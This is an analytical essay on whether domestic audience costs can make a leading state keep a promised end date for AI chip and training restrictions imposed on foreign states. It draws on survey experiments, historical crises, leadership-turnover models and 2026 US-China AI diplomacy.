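# Why Audience Costs May Fail to Enforce Promised End Dates on AI Restrictions That Benefit Foreign States

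## What is promised when AI restrictions are given an end date

A sunset is a clause that ends a restriction on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Legislatures attach sunsets to emergency powers and tax breaks, and diplomats write them into arms treaties. Several proposals would limit work on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Few governments would accept such limits permanently, but a sunset makes the limits easier to accept if governments believe they will end as promised.

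In a hypothetical case, the state that leads the world in AI persuades twenty others not to train their own frontier models or buy the most advanced AI chips, the specialised processors used for training, for ten years. In return, it promises that the restriction will lapse on a named day ten years later, the end date, and that the twenty will then get the same chips and models on the same terms as its own companies. The twenty comply. They leave data centres unbuilt, and their best engineers emigrate or find other work. When the end date arrives, they have done everything they agreed to do, and the leading state still holds the chips and models it promised them.

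One proposed guarantee for such a promise is the audience cost, which is the domestic political support a leader loses by breaking a public international commitment. If voters punish broken promises, foreign governments can count on them to enforce the end date. This may not work for AI restrictions, because the end date arrives years later, probably under other leaders, and few voters may be watching by then. The gains from ending the restrictions also go to foreigners, and a public afraid of AI might want to keep the restrictions even if that breaks the promise.

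### Who gains when the restriction ends

AI restrictions come in two kinds, and an end date means something different in each.

Some proposed restrictions would limit AI development in every state, including the leading one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. Because the ceiling would rise for American and Chinese companies alike, companies in the leading state would also want it raised, and their own government would listen to them.

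A tiered restriction sets one rule for the leading state and a stricter one for certain foreign states. Lifting it mainly benefits those foreign states, so they are best described as beneficiary states. The United States already has a restriction like this. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the most advanced AI chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the second tier of the chipmaker Nvidia's range. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. These controls are unilateral, and China did not accept them in exchange for anything. In the hypothetical bargain, by contrast, the foreign states consent to the restriction because it has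 an end date.

A single plan can combine both kinds of restriction. In addition to a common ceiling, the plan by Scher and colleagues includes export controls on AI chips, sanctions against reluctant states, and an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. A small country could be subject to the ceiling and, if it hesitated to join, to a chip embargo as well. A promised end date is harder to keep for the tiered restrictions, because the state that has to lift them gains little from doing so.

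### Why the leading state may prefer to wait

Suppose ten years of restraint would lose a beneficiary state 40 units of value, and access afterwards would be worth 100. The state should accept the deal only if it puts the chance that the leading state will deliver that access above 40 percent. In general, it should accept when pV is greater than C, where p is the probability of delivery, V is the value of access and C is the loss from restraint.

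By the end date, the leading state has already had C, the benefit of the others' restraint, and cannot lose it retroactively, so C no longer affects its decision. It now compares D, the military and commercial lead it would keep by delaying over states that have held back for a decade, with B, the harm it would suffer from breaking its promise. It keeps the promise if B exceeds D. The leading state may have been sincere when it promised access to get its partners to comply, but ten years later they have already complied.

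D may not stay large. The leading state's chipmakers would like their foreign customers back, and the state loses little by lifting a restriction that no longer holds others back. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own chip supply, although he thought it was many years behind. However, a beneficiary state that has faithfully stayed out of the race has kept D high by doing so.

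The leading state's officials may also delay in good faith, because they sincerely think the danger has not passed, and they may be right. But the beneficiary state cannot tell from abroad whether their doubt is sincere or merely convenient, since they would make the same request for two more years in either case.

Tying hands means making a commitment credible by raising the future cost of breaking it. In the notation above, this means raising B at signing, while the leading state still wants to be believed. B has a domestic part, the audience cost, and a foreign part, the reputation cost, which is the loss of credibility or cooperation that other states impose on a state that breaks its promise.

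### A proposal for how an AI agreement should end

Most proposals to limit AI are vague about how the limits would end. Finke (2026) addressed this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumed that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used in training, with the United States about seven months ahead of China. He also assumed that no signatory can switch off another's chips, which leaves reputation as the main reason for a great power to comply.

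Finke recommends an agreement that runs for five years. During that time, the signatories set up a new organisation to propose relaxation conditions, which are tests that the signatories must see met before they loosen the restriction. The conditions have to cover preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years, or they may terminate it. A state can leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, so signatories could respond in time if an outsider began catching up.

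Finke graded several kinds of conditions for ending restrictions and rated a fixed time limit high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, meaning how well a condition captures whether anyone has dealt with the risk. The date will arrive whether or not AI has become safer. Developers who felt sure of the expiry could also spend the last years preparing a surge, and lobbyists could organize around the approaching date. Finke expected companies with money at stake to work to satisfy a condition whatever its purpose, while other actors might spend resources to keep the agreement in place even after safe development had become possible. A leading state that benefits from its lead could well be one of those other actors.

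He also looked for precedents in nine arms control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and the Montreal Protocol. None of them specifies criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Several have fixed durations. START had a term of 15 years, with a possible five-year extension, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years. The treaties' exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. A negotiator drafting a sunset clause for AI restrictions can therefore copy a duration from these treaties but would have to write new criteria for deciding that the danger is over.

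Finke's plan assumes a cap on all signatories and requires the parties' consent to extend it, so a state that wants delay has to persuade the others. A tiered restriction lacks this protection when it consists of the leading state's own export licences, because that state can prolong it alone. Its licensing office can keep refusing applications, and if the old rule has expired, the government can issue a new one.

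### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

Governments are a long way from signing anything like this. The US and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In Washington that September, they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to tell the other. The two governments also described the deal differently. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council used "AI", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

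On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would cover sharing good practice on testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and the incident channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported those remarks and added that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. The dialogue came without a commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

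Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader understanding on safety but gave no terms. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The next meeting should be at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

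These accounts describe no cap on training, let alone one with an end date. The one hard restriction between the two countries, on chips, became tighter in the week of the summit. As of early December 2026, no AI agreement with the kind of sunset described here appears to exist, so any judgment about whether voters would enforce one has to rest on theory and similar cases.

### How voters are supposed to secure a promise to foreigners

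The theory comes from the study of war. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled an international crisis as a war of attrition, a contest that lasts until one side gives up or attacks. At every moment each leader chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who is bluffing has reason to back down early, while that cost is low, so a leader who stays in as it grows is probably not bluffing. The rival could not learn this from words alone.

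Fearon found, surprisingly, that once a crisis has begun, the publicly known balance of military power has no direct effect on who backs down. Relative audience costs determine the outcome, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. He concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states can.

The audience-cost mechanism would enforce an end date in four steps. The president of the leading state announces the date in public. If the date passes and the licences have still not been granted, everybody can see the breach. Voters then withdraw their support. The beneficiary state's negotiators foresee this at the signing, judge that no president would accept that loss of support, and so believe the commitment. When the mechanism works, nobody observes the punishment, because the prospect of it is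 enough to make the president keep the promise.

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, drew from the literature two reasons why voters might care that a leader broke a promise to foreigners. One is that a leader caught bluffing damages the country's credibility in later bargaining, and voters can repair the damage by replacing the leader. The other is that the failed bluff shows voters that the leader is incompetent. Neither reason requires voters to have liked the policy. In the theory, someone who would be happy to keep advanced chips from foreigners forever might still punish a president for promising to lift the restriction and then reneging. Experiments have found a penalty of this sort for leaders who back down from threats, though its size is a separate question.

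### What the mechanism needs

Both of those answers assume that the leader being punished is the one who made the commitment. Removing a leader who bluffed restores credibility because the bluff was that leader's own, and the bluff reveals that leader's incompetence. Neither answer applies to a president who inherits a ten-year-old promise from a rival party, because that president did not bluff.

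Enough of the public also has to be paying attention. Weeks treated punishing a leader as a coordination problem, in which each person joins in only when enough others seem likely to. Elections solve much of that problem in a democracy, but voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they have never heard of. The audience can be a smaller group than the mass public. Fearon's list of historical audiences includes rival ministers, Senate committees and politburos, and Weeks found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in signalling resolve during military disputes. So a one-party state could in principle be the leading state and still face an audience.

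Audience costs also require a breach that people can recognise, which depends heavily on how the sunset is designed. Anyone can tell whether a fixed date has passed, but a government can always say that a condition such as "adequate preparedness for rogue AI" has not yet been met, and few voters could contradict it. Conditions that track risk better therefore tend to make a breach harder to see. Finke's two-year extension raises a mild form of this problem, because an extension that the treaty permits breaks no promise for voters to punish.

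Voters who see the breach must also mind it. According to Weeks, they must think it worse for a leader to make a threat and back down than never to have made it. For a sunset, they must think it worse for a leader to promise access and withhold it than never to have promised it.

Weeks added the requirement that foreigners can see that the leader is open to punishment. She thought this was easy to meet, because foreigners can see well enough who is able to remove whom in a stable country. It is harder to meet over ten years, because the beneficiary state has to judge at the signing how secure a future leader will be, without knowing who that leader is or what will worry voters about AI by then.

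Fearon built his model for threats in crises, so none of this is a fault in it. In those crises, the same leaders face each other throughout, and the audience cost rises as the confrontation continues. A sunset has a long quiet period between the promise and the test, and the theory does not imply that the cost keeps rising during that period. Failing to carry out a threat is also a different kind of breach, called backing out, whereas a leading state that keeps restricting after it promised to stop is backing in, or doing what it promised not to do. The disappointed voters in Fearon's crises have watched their country give way to a rival, but when a leading state overrules the end date of a tiered restriction, the rival goes without and the voters' own country keeps its lead.

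## How large the domestic penalty for a broken promise is

Leaders who expect heavy punishment for an empty threat tend not to make one, which makes the penalty hard to measure from history. The empty threats on record are mostly ones that leaders expected to survive, so a historian who counts punishments may find few even where the fear of punishment is strong. Political scientists call this a selection effect. Many avoid it by describing an invented crisis to survey respondents and randomly varying whether the leader keeps or breaks a commitment.

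### The penalty for an empty threat

Most of these surveys follow a design that Michael Tomz published in 2007 in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. Each member of a nationally representative sample of American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In others the president threatened to use force against the invader, the invasion continued, and the president did not carry out the threat. The United States stayed out in both versions, so any difference in approval had to come from the threat. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motives and strength, as well as the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on one kind of crisis.

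Approval was 16 percentage points lower for a president who threatened and backed down than for one who stayed out. The penalty was larger when the president had made a show of force before backing down.

Tomz also asked people why they disapproved. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72 percent of respondents objected that the president had said one thing and done another. The figure drops to 61 percent without those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most respondents worried about their country's reputation for resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm in a confrontation, and a minority objected to the dishonesty itself. A government that keeps withholding chips after the promised end of AI restrictions does not look weak, so people who minded the dishonesty have a clearer reason to object than those who worried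 about resolve.

The basic result holds up well, although 16 points may be somewhat high. In early 2023, researchers repeated the comparison in surveys in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about three thousand attentive respondents in each country. The penalty appeared in all seven, but on average it was about half the size of Tomz's. Party loyalty did not erase the penalty in one unusual test, an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition described in *Is There a Trump Effect?* Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for making a threat and backing down.

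There is more doubt about what the penalty is for. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, described experiments he ran with Nicholas Sambanis. They argued that respondents mainly punish incompetence, meaning failure to get the outcome the audience wanted or expected. A respondent who reads only that a president "backed down" has to guess why, and may suppose that the president misjudged the enemy or that the intervention was hopeless from the start. Those guesses affect approval, and the standard design counts their effect as a penalty for inconsistency. In one of their experiments, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. When they told respondents that Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed, approval for staying out fell, so backing down looked less bad by comparison.

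Nomikos and Sambanis also ran a placebo test in which some American respondents judged a foreign leader instead of their own president. If Americans punish empty threats to protect America's reputation, they should not care when a foreign leader makes one, but the respondents still disapproved. Nomikos took this as evidence that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, and that surveys bring out this dislike by drawing attention to the inconsistency.

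A general dislike of broken promises could enforce an end date as well as concern for the national reputation could, so the difference between these motives matters little to a beneficiary state. The incompetence finding is a bigger problem for it, because a president who prolongs an AI restriction, and with it the country's lead, has not obviously failed at anything. If most of the 16-point penalty is for failure, a president who breaks a promised end date would face only the remainder.

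### From threats to promises

Tomz's respondents judged a president who did too little after a threat. Prolonging a restriction is a case of backing in, or acting after promising not to, which Levy and colleagues tested. They pointed out that earlier researchers had treated a president's statement that the country would stay out of a conflict as final, although presidents sometimes go back on such statements. Woodrow Wilson, for example, campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and took it to war in 1917.

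The researchers recruited 2,226 Americans between June and August 2014 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The sample was younger and better educated than the country as a whole, with 86 percent under 44, though the results looked similar within subgroups. Everyone read about an invasion like the one in Tomz's study. The president either threatened to send troops or said that the United States would stay out, and then either sent troops or did not. Two further groups read about a president who changed course after receiving new information, and military experts agreed with the president. Each of the six groups had between 365 and 378 people.

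| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

To isolate the penalty for inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Among presidents who kept troops at home, the one who had threatened to send them scored 22 points lower (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 30). Among those who sent troops, the one who had promised to stay out scored 12 points lower (4 to 19). The penalty for backing in, or breaking a promise to stay out, was therefore little more than half the penalty for backing out of a threat.

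A president who has already made the promise is choosing between keeping it and breaking it. On the same figures, keeping the promise to stay out got 51 percent approval and breaking it got 41, a loss of 10 points. A president who broke it but cited new information and expert agreement also got 51 percent, and so lost nothing.

That last figure should worry a beneficiary state, because the leading state's officials will almost certainly have new information about AI by the end date, and some experts will say that the danger has not passed. If voters respond as these respondents did, the explanation a cautious government would naturally give would also remove the penalty. In a later survey, the researchers tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Either one reduced the penalty for inconsistency, and intelligence had a slightly larger effect.

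The share of respondents who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American commitments rose by more than 30 points when the president backed in, about as much as when the president backed out. But the share who called the president incompetent rose by only 8 points for backing in, against more than 30 for backing out, and there was little sign that respondents thought backing in had hurt the country's general reputation. Voters can apparently recognise that a broken promise makes their country less credible and still mostly forgive a president who seems to have acted sensibly. This fits Nomikos's emphasis on competence, although Levy and colleagues concluded that consistency matters to the public.

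Respondents forgave backing in more readily, apparently in part because some assumed the president had new information. Even when the story mentioned none, people were 8 points more likely to think the president had received some if the president had backed in. Levy and colleagues also suspected that respondents heard the promise to stay out as a promise to stay out "at this time", which a later intervention would not clearly break.

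A fixed end date removes that second excuse, because nobody can read "the restriction lapses on 1 January" as a statement about the government's current mood. The penalty for breaking the promise might therefore be larger than 12 points. A relaxation condition brings the excuse back because it is open to dispute.

In other ways, the experiment probably overstates the penalty for breaking a promised end date. Its president broke the promise by sending soldiers into a war, which voters would easily notice, whereas a government breaks an end date by leaving an existing rule in place. Levy and colleagues noted that the promise to stay out was addressed to Americans at least as much as to foreigners. It also offered the foreign state no reward. In the AI bargain, the government makes its promise to another country, and breaking it denies that country chips and models that many voters may not want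 it to have.

Even the 12-point penalty may not exist. In *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, Takei and Paolino (2022) repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and again found a penalty for backing out. But a president who promised to stay out and then went in got as much support as one who acted consistently. Takei and Paolino suggested that scholars may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that the penalty depends on period and context.

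One survey found a modest penalty, with the lower end of the estimate at only 4 points, and another found none, so the size of the penalty remains uncertain. But a negotiator for a beneficiary state who needs assurance for ten years should not count on a 12-point penalty, let alone the 22 points that the same researchers found for threats.

### Few punishments in the historical record

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They concentrated on crises in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, and picked the cases that should have suited the theory best, such as those with a clear ultimatum. They found no clear example of a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it, which would have been the most telling evidence.

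"The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" gives four reasons why audience costs rarely matter. Leaders seldom make threats that bind them unambiguously, because they want room to change their minds. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. They also care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat. Finally, the authoritarian governments being threatened do not reason about democratic voters the way the theory requires.

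The Suez crisis of 1956 illustrates the second reason. Britain and France issued an ultimatum to Egypt over the canal, bombed Egyptian airfields, landed a small force and then withdrew under American financial pressure, a very public failure to follow through. Yet in September, before the ultimatum, 49 percent of British respondents had opposed giving Egypt one, and only 34 percent had favoured it. Just after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the situation. Eden resigned in January 1957 for health reasons, although some hawkish members of his party may have encouraged him to go, and the Conservatives increased their majority in 1959. Labour critics attacked Eden for making the threat rather than the government for abandoning it.

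President Jimmy Carter suffered at home during the Iran hostage crisis, but the public turned against his patience before he threatened military action in April 1980. Iranian students had seized the US embassy in Tehran the previous November, and by January 58 percent thought Carter should have done more to end the crisis. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints about a gap between his threats and actions. People wanted the hostages back and resented the humiliation, and they would have done so even if he had never threatened anything.

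India's 1962 border war with China is a similar case. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published the two countries' diplomatic correspondence in 1959, and some historians think the resulting anger trapped him in a confrontation. Snyder and Borghard replied that Indians were angry because they saw China taking Indian territory, and that Nehru had wanted a hard line all along.

All of this concerns threats, but the lesson from Suez applies fairly well to promises. The British public did not punish Eden for dropping an ultimatum that most of them had never wanted. Voters who want to keep an AI restriction are in much the same position when a president fails to lift it. They may feel that the government should never have promised an end date and be relieved that it ignored the date.

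Leaders dislike making commitments as clear as a fixed end date, so when the treaty is drafted, the leading state's negotiators will probably ask for an extension clause or a national security exception. Either would make it less clear whether the state had broken its promise.

Defenders of the theory can argue that the penalty is hard to see in the historical record because leaders avoid threats they would be punished for abandoning. Snyder and Borghard thought this went too far. Tying hands works only if the leader really risks punishment, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, so the punishment should sometimes be observable. Gartzke and Lupu only partly defended the theory against critics who relied on case studies. They shared the critics' ambivalence about audience costs but were "not convinced by their evidence".

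Snyder and Borghard also excluded promises, as well as any commitment a government had made well before a crisis. A sunset is both, so their cases do not show that a broken end date would go unpunished. But the cases do make it unwise to assume that a president would lose as much support in office as in a survey, particularly since, as Snyder and Borghard noted, a survey draws people's attention to the broken commitment in a way that the news may not.

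### Whether foreign governments can see the penalty

A domestic penalty reassures a beneficiary state only if that state's government knows about the penalty. Snyder and Borghard doubted that authoritarian governments do, citing psychological research in which people tended to see an opponent as more united and less constrained by circumstances than it was. If Chinese officials see Washington this way, they will not consider whether American voters would punish a president who ignored the end date.

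In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans, recruited through the platform Prolific in October 2025, about a hypothetical dispute set in 2035. Country A objects to an American military base in a neighbouring state. Its leader either makes no threat or threatens to remove the base by force if the United States does not leave. The Americans stay, and Country A does nothing. Respondents read that Country A was either a democracy or a dictatorship, then said whether they thought its people would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

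Perceived approval was 28.6 points lower when the leader had made an empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A threat also made people more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. So respondents saw an audience cost in both kinds of government, as Weeks's work on autocracies would suggest.

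This is better evidence than the theory had before, and it weakens Snyder and Borghard's fourth reason. But officials, not the public, will negotiate an AI agreement. Takei and colleagues chose a public sample partly because modest effects are hard to detect in small samples of officials, and they pointed to earlier work in which Israeli legislators judged resolve much as the American public did. It is not yet known whether officials in Beijing or in a small beneficiary state would answer the same way. The rise in credibility also does not prove the mechanism, since people may believe a threat because they expect the leader to fear voters, but they may equally be thinking of the leader's standing with other governments.

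Foreigners could also overestimate the penalty. The respondents guessed that Country A's leader would lose 28.6 points, while Tomz found a loss of 16 points and Levy and colleagues a loss of 22 when they asked Americans about an American president. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is loose. But a beneficiary state that sees a leader publicly endorse an end date might expect a penalty like the one for an empty threat, when the real penalty for backing in is 12 points or nothing. It would then overestimate the chance of delivery and might accept ten years of restraint that it should have refused, leaving it worse off than if it had never heard of the penalty.

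### When voters help to enforce the promise

The earlier comparison had the leading state keep its promise if B, the harm from breaking it, exceeded D, the gain from delay. The evidence on voters makes it possible to split B into parts. The condition below is this text's own illustration and does not come from any of the studies above. The leader keeps the promise if

k(bP − V) + F + E > G

where every term is in the same units of political value.

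P is the penalty from a voter who notices the breach and blames the leader. The share of voters who notice is k. The share of the blame that falls on the sitting leader is b, which may be well below 1 if somebody else made the promise. V, which earlier stood for the value of access, is now the approval that the leader gains by keeping the restriction. F is the damage to reputation abroad, E is the penalty that elite audiences such as officials and legislators impose, and G is the gain from delay, previously D.

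The experiments measured P under conditions favorable to audience costs. Every respondent read about the broken commitment, so k was 1. The president who broke it had also made it, so b was 1. The researchers compared presidents who ended up with the same policy, so V canceled out.

In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, the penalty for backing in was 12 points, but V offset part of it. Among presidents who kept their word, the one who sent troops was 2 points more popular than the one who stayed out, so V was 2. Breaking the promise would therefore lower a president's popularity by 12 minus 2, or 10 points, from 51 to 41 percent. V made little difference here because the public hardly preferred one policy to the other. With AI restrictions, V could be much larger.

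This example measures every term in points of approval and sets P at 16, as in Tomz's experiment. The other numbers are assumptions. In the first case, the president who made the promise is still in office, 80 percent of voters notice the breach, and keeping the restriction wins no approval. The public term, k(bP − V), is then 0.8 × 16, or 12.8. If the gain from delay is worth 5, the president keeps the promise even without pressure from foreign governments or elites.

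Ten years later, a successor might bear half the blame, with one voter in five paying attention and the restriction worth 10 points of approval. The public term would then be 0.2 × (8 − 10), or −0.4, meaning that voters would slightly reward the leader for breaking the promise.

The beneficiary state would naturally respond with a publicity campaign in the leading state, using advertisements and interviews to remind voters of what their government promised. Suppose the campaign works and 80 percent of voters are now paying attention. The public term becomes 0.8 × (8 − 10), or −1.6. The campaign has made things worse for the beneficiary state, because each additional voter who notices is, on balance, pleased that the restriction is still there.

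Publicity helps only when bP exceeds V. With P at 16 and V at 10, the sitting leader must therefore bear more than 62.5 percent of the blame. If P is 12, as Levy and colleagues found for backing in, the threshold rises to about 83 percent. If P is 8, roughly the average for empty threats in the seven-country surveys, no share of the blame is enough. And if Takei and Paolino are right that backing in carries no penalty, publicity cannot help if the public favors the restriction at all.

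The condition assumes that the same voters notice both the broken promise and the continuing restriction, a simplification that could matter. Many people might know about the restriction and like it without having heard that it was supposed to end. Suppose that 80 percent know about the restriction and only 20 percent know about the promise. With the blame still at one half, the public term is 0.2 × 8 minus 0.8 × 10, or −6.4. Telling the rest of that 80 percent about the promise would improve it to −1.6. A campaign to tell them may therefore be worth running where the restriction is well known and the promise is not, but it can only reduce the reward for breaking the promise, not turn it into a penalty. With the gain from delay still at 5, foreign governments and elites would have to impose penalties totaling more than 6.6, even after the campaign, before the leader lifted the restriction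 on time.

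## Promises inherited from an earlier government

A ten-year promise by an American president will almost certainly come due under a different president. The Twenty-Second Amendment to the US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so a president who enters office by election can normally serve at most eight years. A vice president who takes over with no more than two years left in a term can still win two elections, but can serve at most ten years in total. A president could also be in office on both dates by leaving and returning, though no negotiator would plan on that. Donald Trump did return, so a ten-year promise he made in early 2017 would come due in early 2027, during his second term.

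If a president signs in December 2026, the end date falls in December 2036, a month after a presidential election and a month before an inauguration. The president at that time will probably never run again, having just lost the election, reached the two-term limit or won a second term. That makes it a very poor time for a beneficiary state that relies on voters to punish a breach. The state could ask for a date in the spring of 2036 instead, but an approaching election helps only if voters dislike the breach more than they like the restriction.

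Shorter agreements are less likely to outlast the government that signed them. The five-year agreement that Finke recommends could end under the president who signed it if that president signed in the first three years of a first term and won a second. If the parties used the two-year extension, the president would have to sign in the first year.

Most parliamentary systems do not limit how long a prime minister can serve, and tenure varies widely. Angela Merkel was chancellor of Germany for sixteen years, long enough to make a ten-year promise and keep it. Britain had six prime ministers between 2016 and 2024. A party can also replace its prime minister between elections, so a foreign government cannot know in advance when the next change will come.

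China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012 and could still be in charge in December 2036, at the age of 83. If China were the leading state, the same person might therefore make the promise and later decide whether to keep it. If Xi had gone by then, foreigners could infer little from his successor's coming from the same party. Ratner's *The Leftovers* summarises work by the political scientists Cathy Xuanxuan Wu, Amanda Licht and Scott Wolford on how rival states judge new leaders. In a democracy, rivals can assume that a new leader from the same party wants much the same as the last one, whereas a new party arrives with a "comparatively blank slate". A new autocrat has so much personal power over foreign policy that rivals are at first uncertain what the leader wants, even if the old coalition stays in place.

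### Why voters might spare a successor

A president who ignores a predecessor's promise has not broken their own word. If the new president campaigned against the deal, lifting the restriction would break a campaign promise, and the voters most likely to object would be those who elected the new president.

Some evidence from wars suggests that voters make this distinction. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, cite a 2011 study by Sarah Croco, who found that publics punish leaders responsible for a bad outcome in war but spare those who were not in charge at the start. The comparison is imperfect because a leader can keep an inherited end date but may have no good way out of an inherited, failing war. A successor who breaks the promise did not make it but is responsible for the breach, so b, the share of the blame that falls on the sitting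 leader, should be above zero.

No published experiment appears to vary whether the leader who breaks an international promise is the one who made it. Researchers could easily test this by repeating the survey by Levy and colleagues, in which a president promises to stay out of a war and then sends troops, and telling half the respondents that the previous president made the promise. Comparing the penalties in the two groups would give an estimate of b. Until then, the figure of one half in the earlier example is a guess.

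The closest evidence comes from climate policy. In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) argued that voters hold leaders to public climate pledges "whether made or inherited". Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions, so the pledge belongs to the country more than to any one leader. In one of their experiments, American respondents were told whether a sitting president's policies were compatible with the US pledge and whether comparable countries were on course to meet their own targets. Democrats, Republicans and independents all disapproved of a president who fell short, especially when the other countries were on course.

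People who want stronger climate policy might disapprove of a president with weak climate policies even if there were no pledge, so another experiment held the strength of the policy constant. All respondents read about a president with broadly pro-climate policies, and some also read that those policies would probably help the country meet its climate goals. Those respondents approved of the president more than the others did.

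These results are encouraging for a beneficiary state because voters apparently can punish a president for missing a national target, especially when other countries have done their part, as the beneficiary states will have done for ten years. But Casler and colleagues varied the president's record, not who made the pledge, so respondents may have assumed that the president had made it or at least supported it. The penalty also did not always affect which candidate respondents chose. When the candidates differed in many other ways, Republicans' support for climate accords did not change their choice.

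### Punishing only the leader who cheats

Foreign governments might be able to give voters a reason to remove a successor who breaks the promise, even if those voters do not care about consistency. McGillivray and Smith (2005) show how in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, using a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In their version, each state chooses how much to cooperate and sees the other's behaviour imperfectly.

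In the model, foreign states that see a leader cheat refuse all further cooperation while that leader is in office, but they are willing to cooperate with the next one. The cheater's citizens can then keep the leader and go without the cooperation, or replace the leader and get it back. They replace the leader if doing so would harm them less than losing the cooperation. If losing the cooperation would do 10 units of harm and replacing the leader would do 4, they replace the leader. If replacing the leader would do 15, because the leader controls the army and the courts, they keep the leader.

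A leader who is easy to replace would therefore lose the job by cheating. Other states can see this, so they can safely make deeper agreements with such a leader than with an entrenched one. The citizens only have to want the cooperation back, even if they do not feel strongly about honesty or national honour.

The model appears at first to solve the problem of inherited promises, because foreign states punish the leader who cheats rather than the leader who signed. A president who keeps the restriction after its end date has cheated, regardless of what that president said ten years earlier. If the beneficiary states can credibly refuse to cooperate with this president, voters have the same reason to act as if the president had signed the agreement.

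The president who signs the agreement has nothing at stake, because foreign states cannot punish someone who left office long before the breach. That president can also claim credit for ten years of foreign restraint. A president would therefore be happy to sign whether they expected the country to keep its word or to cheat, so the signature is poor evidence of what the country will do.

The citizens' calculation also changes if they like the restriction. Suppose again that foreign cooperation is worth 10 to them and that they lose 4 by replacing the president, but that the restriction is worth 7 to them. To get the cooperation back, they need a new president who will lift the restriction. They would gain 10 but lose 11, so they keep the current president. A small beneficiary state is in an even weaker position, because its cooperation may be worth much less than 10 to the leading state.

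In the model, a change of leader restores relations, which could work against the beneficiary states. If a president let the end date pass in December 2036 and left office in January, the new president would not yet have cheated anyone, so foreign states following the rule should resume cooperation even though the restriction would still be in force. They could keep up the pressure by treating each further month of restriction as a new breach by the new president. If they instead resumed cooperation and gave the new president a year to review the policy, the leading state would have escaped punishment just by holding an election.

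A beneficiary state would also like a leader to fear being caught cheating and to still be in office on the end date, but these two preferences are in tension. Leaders whom citizens can easily replace have the most to fear from being caught, but are also the least likely to be in office ten years later. An entrenched autocrat may well still be in office on the end date but has less reason to worry about being caught.

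### Governments with other aims

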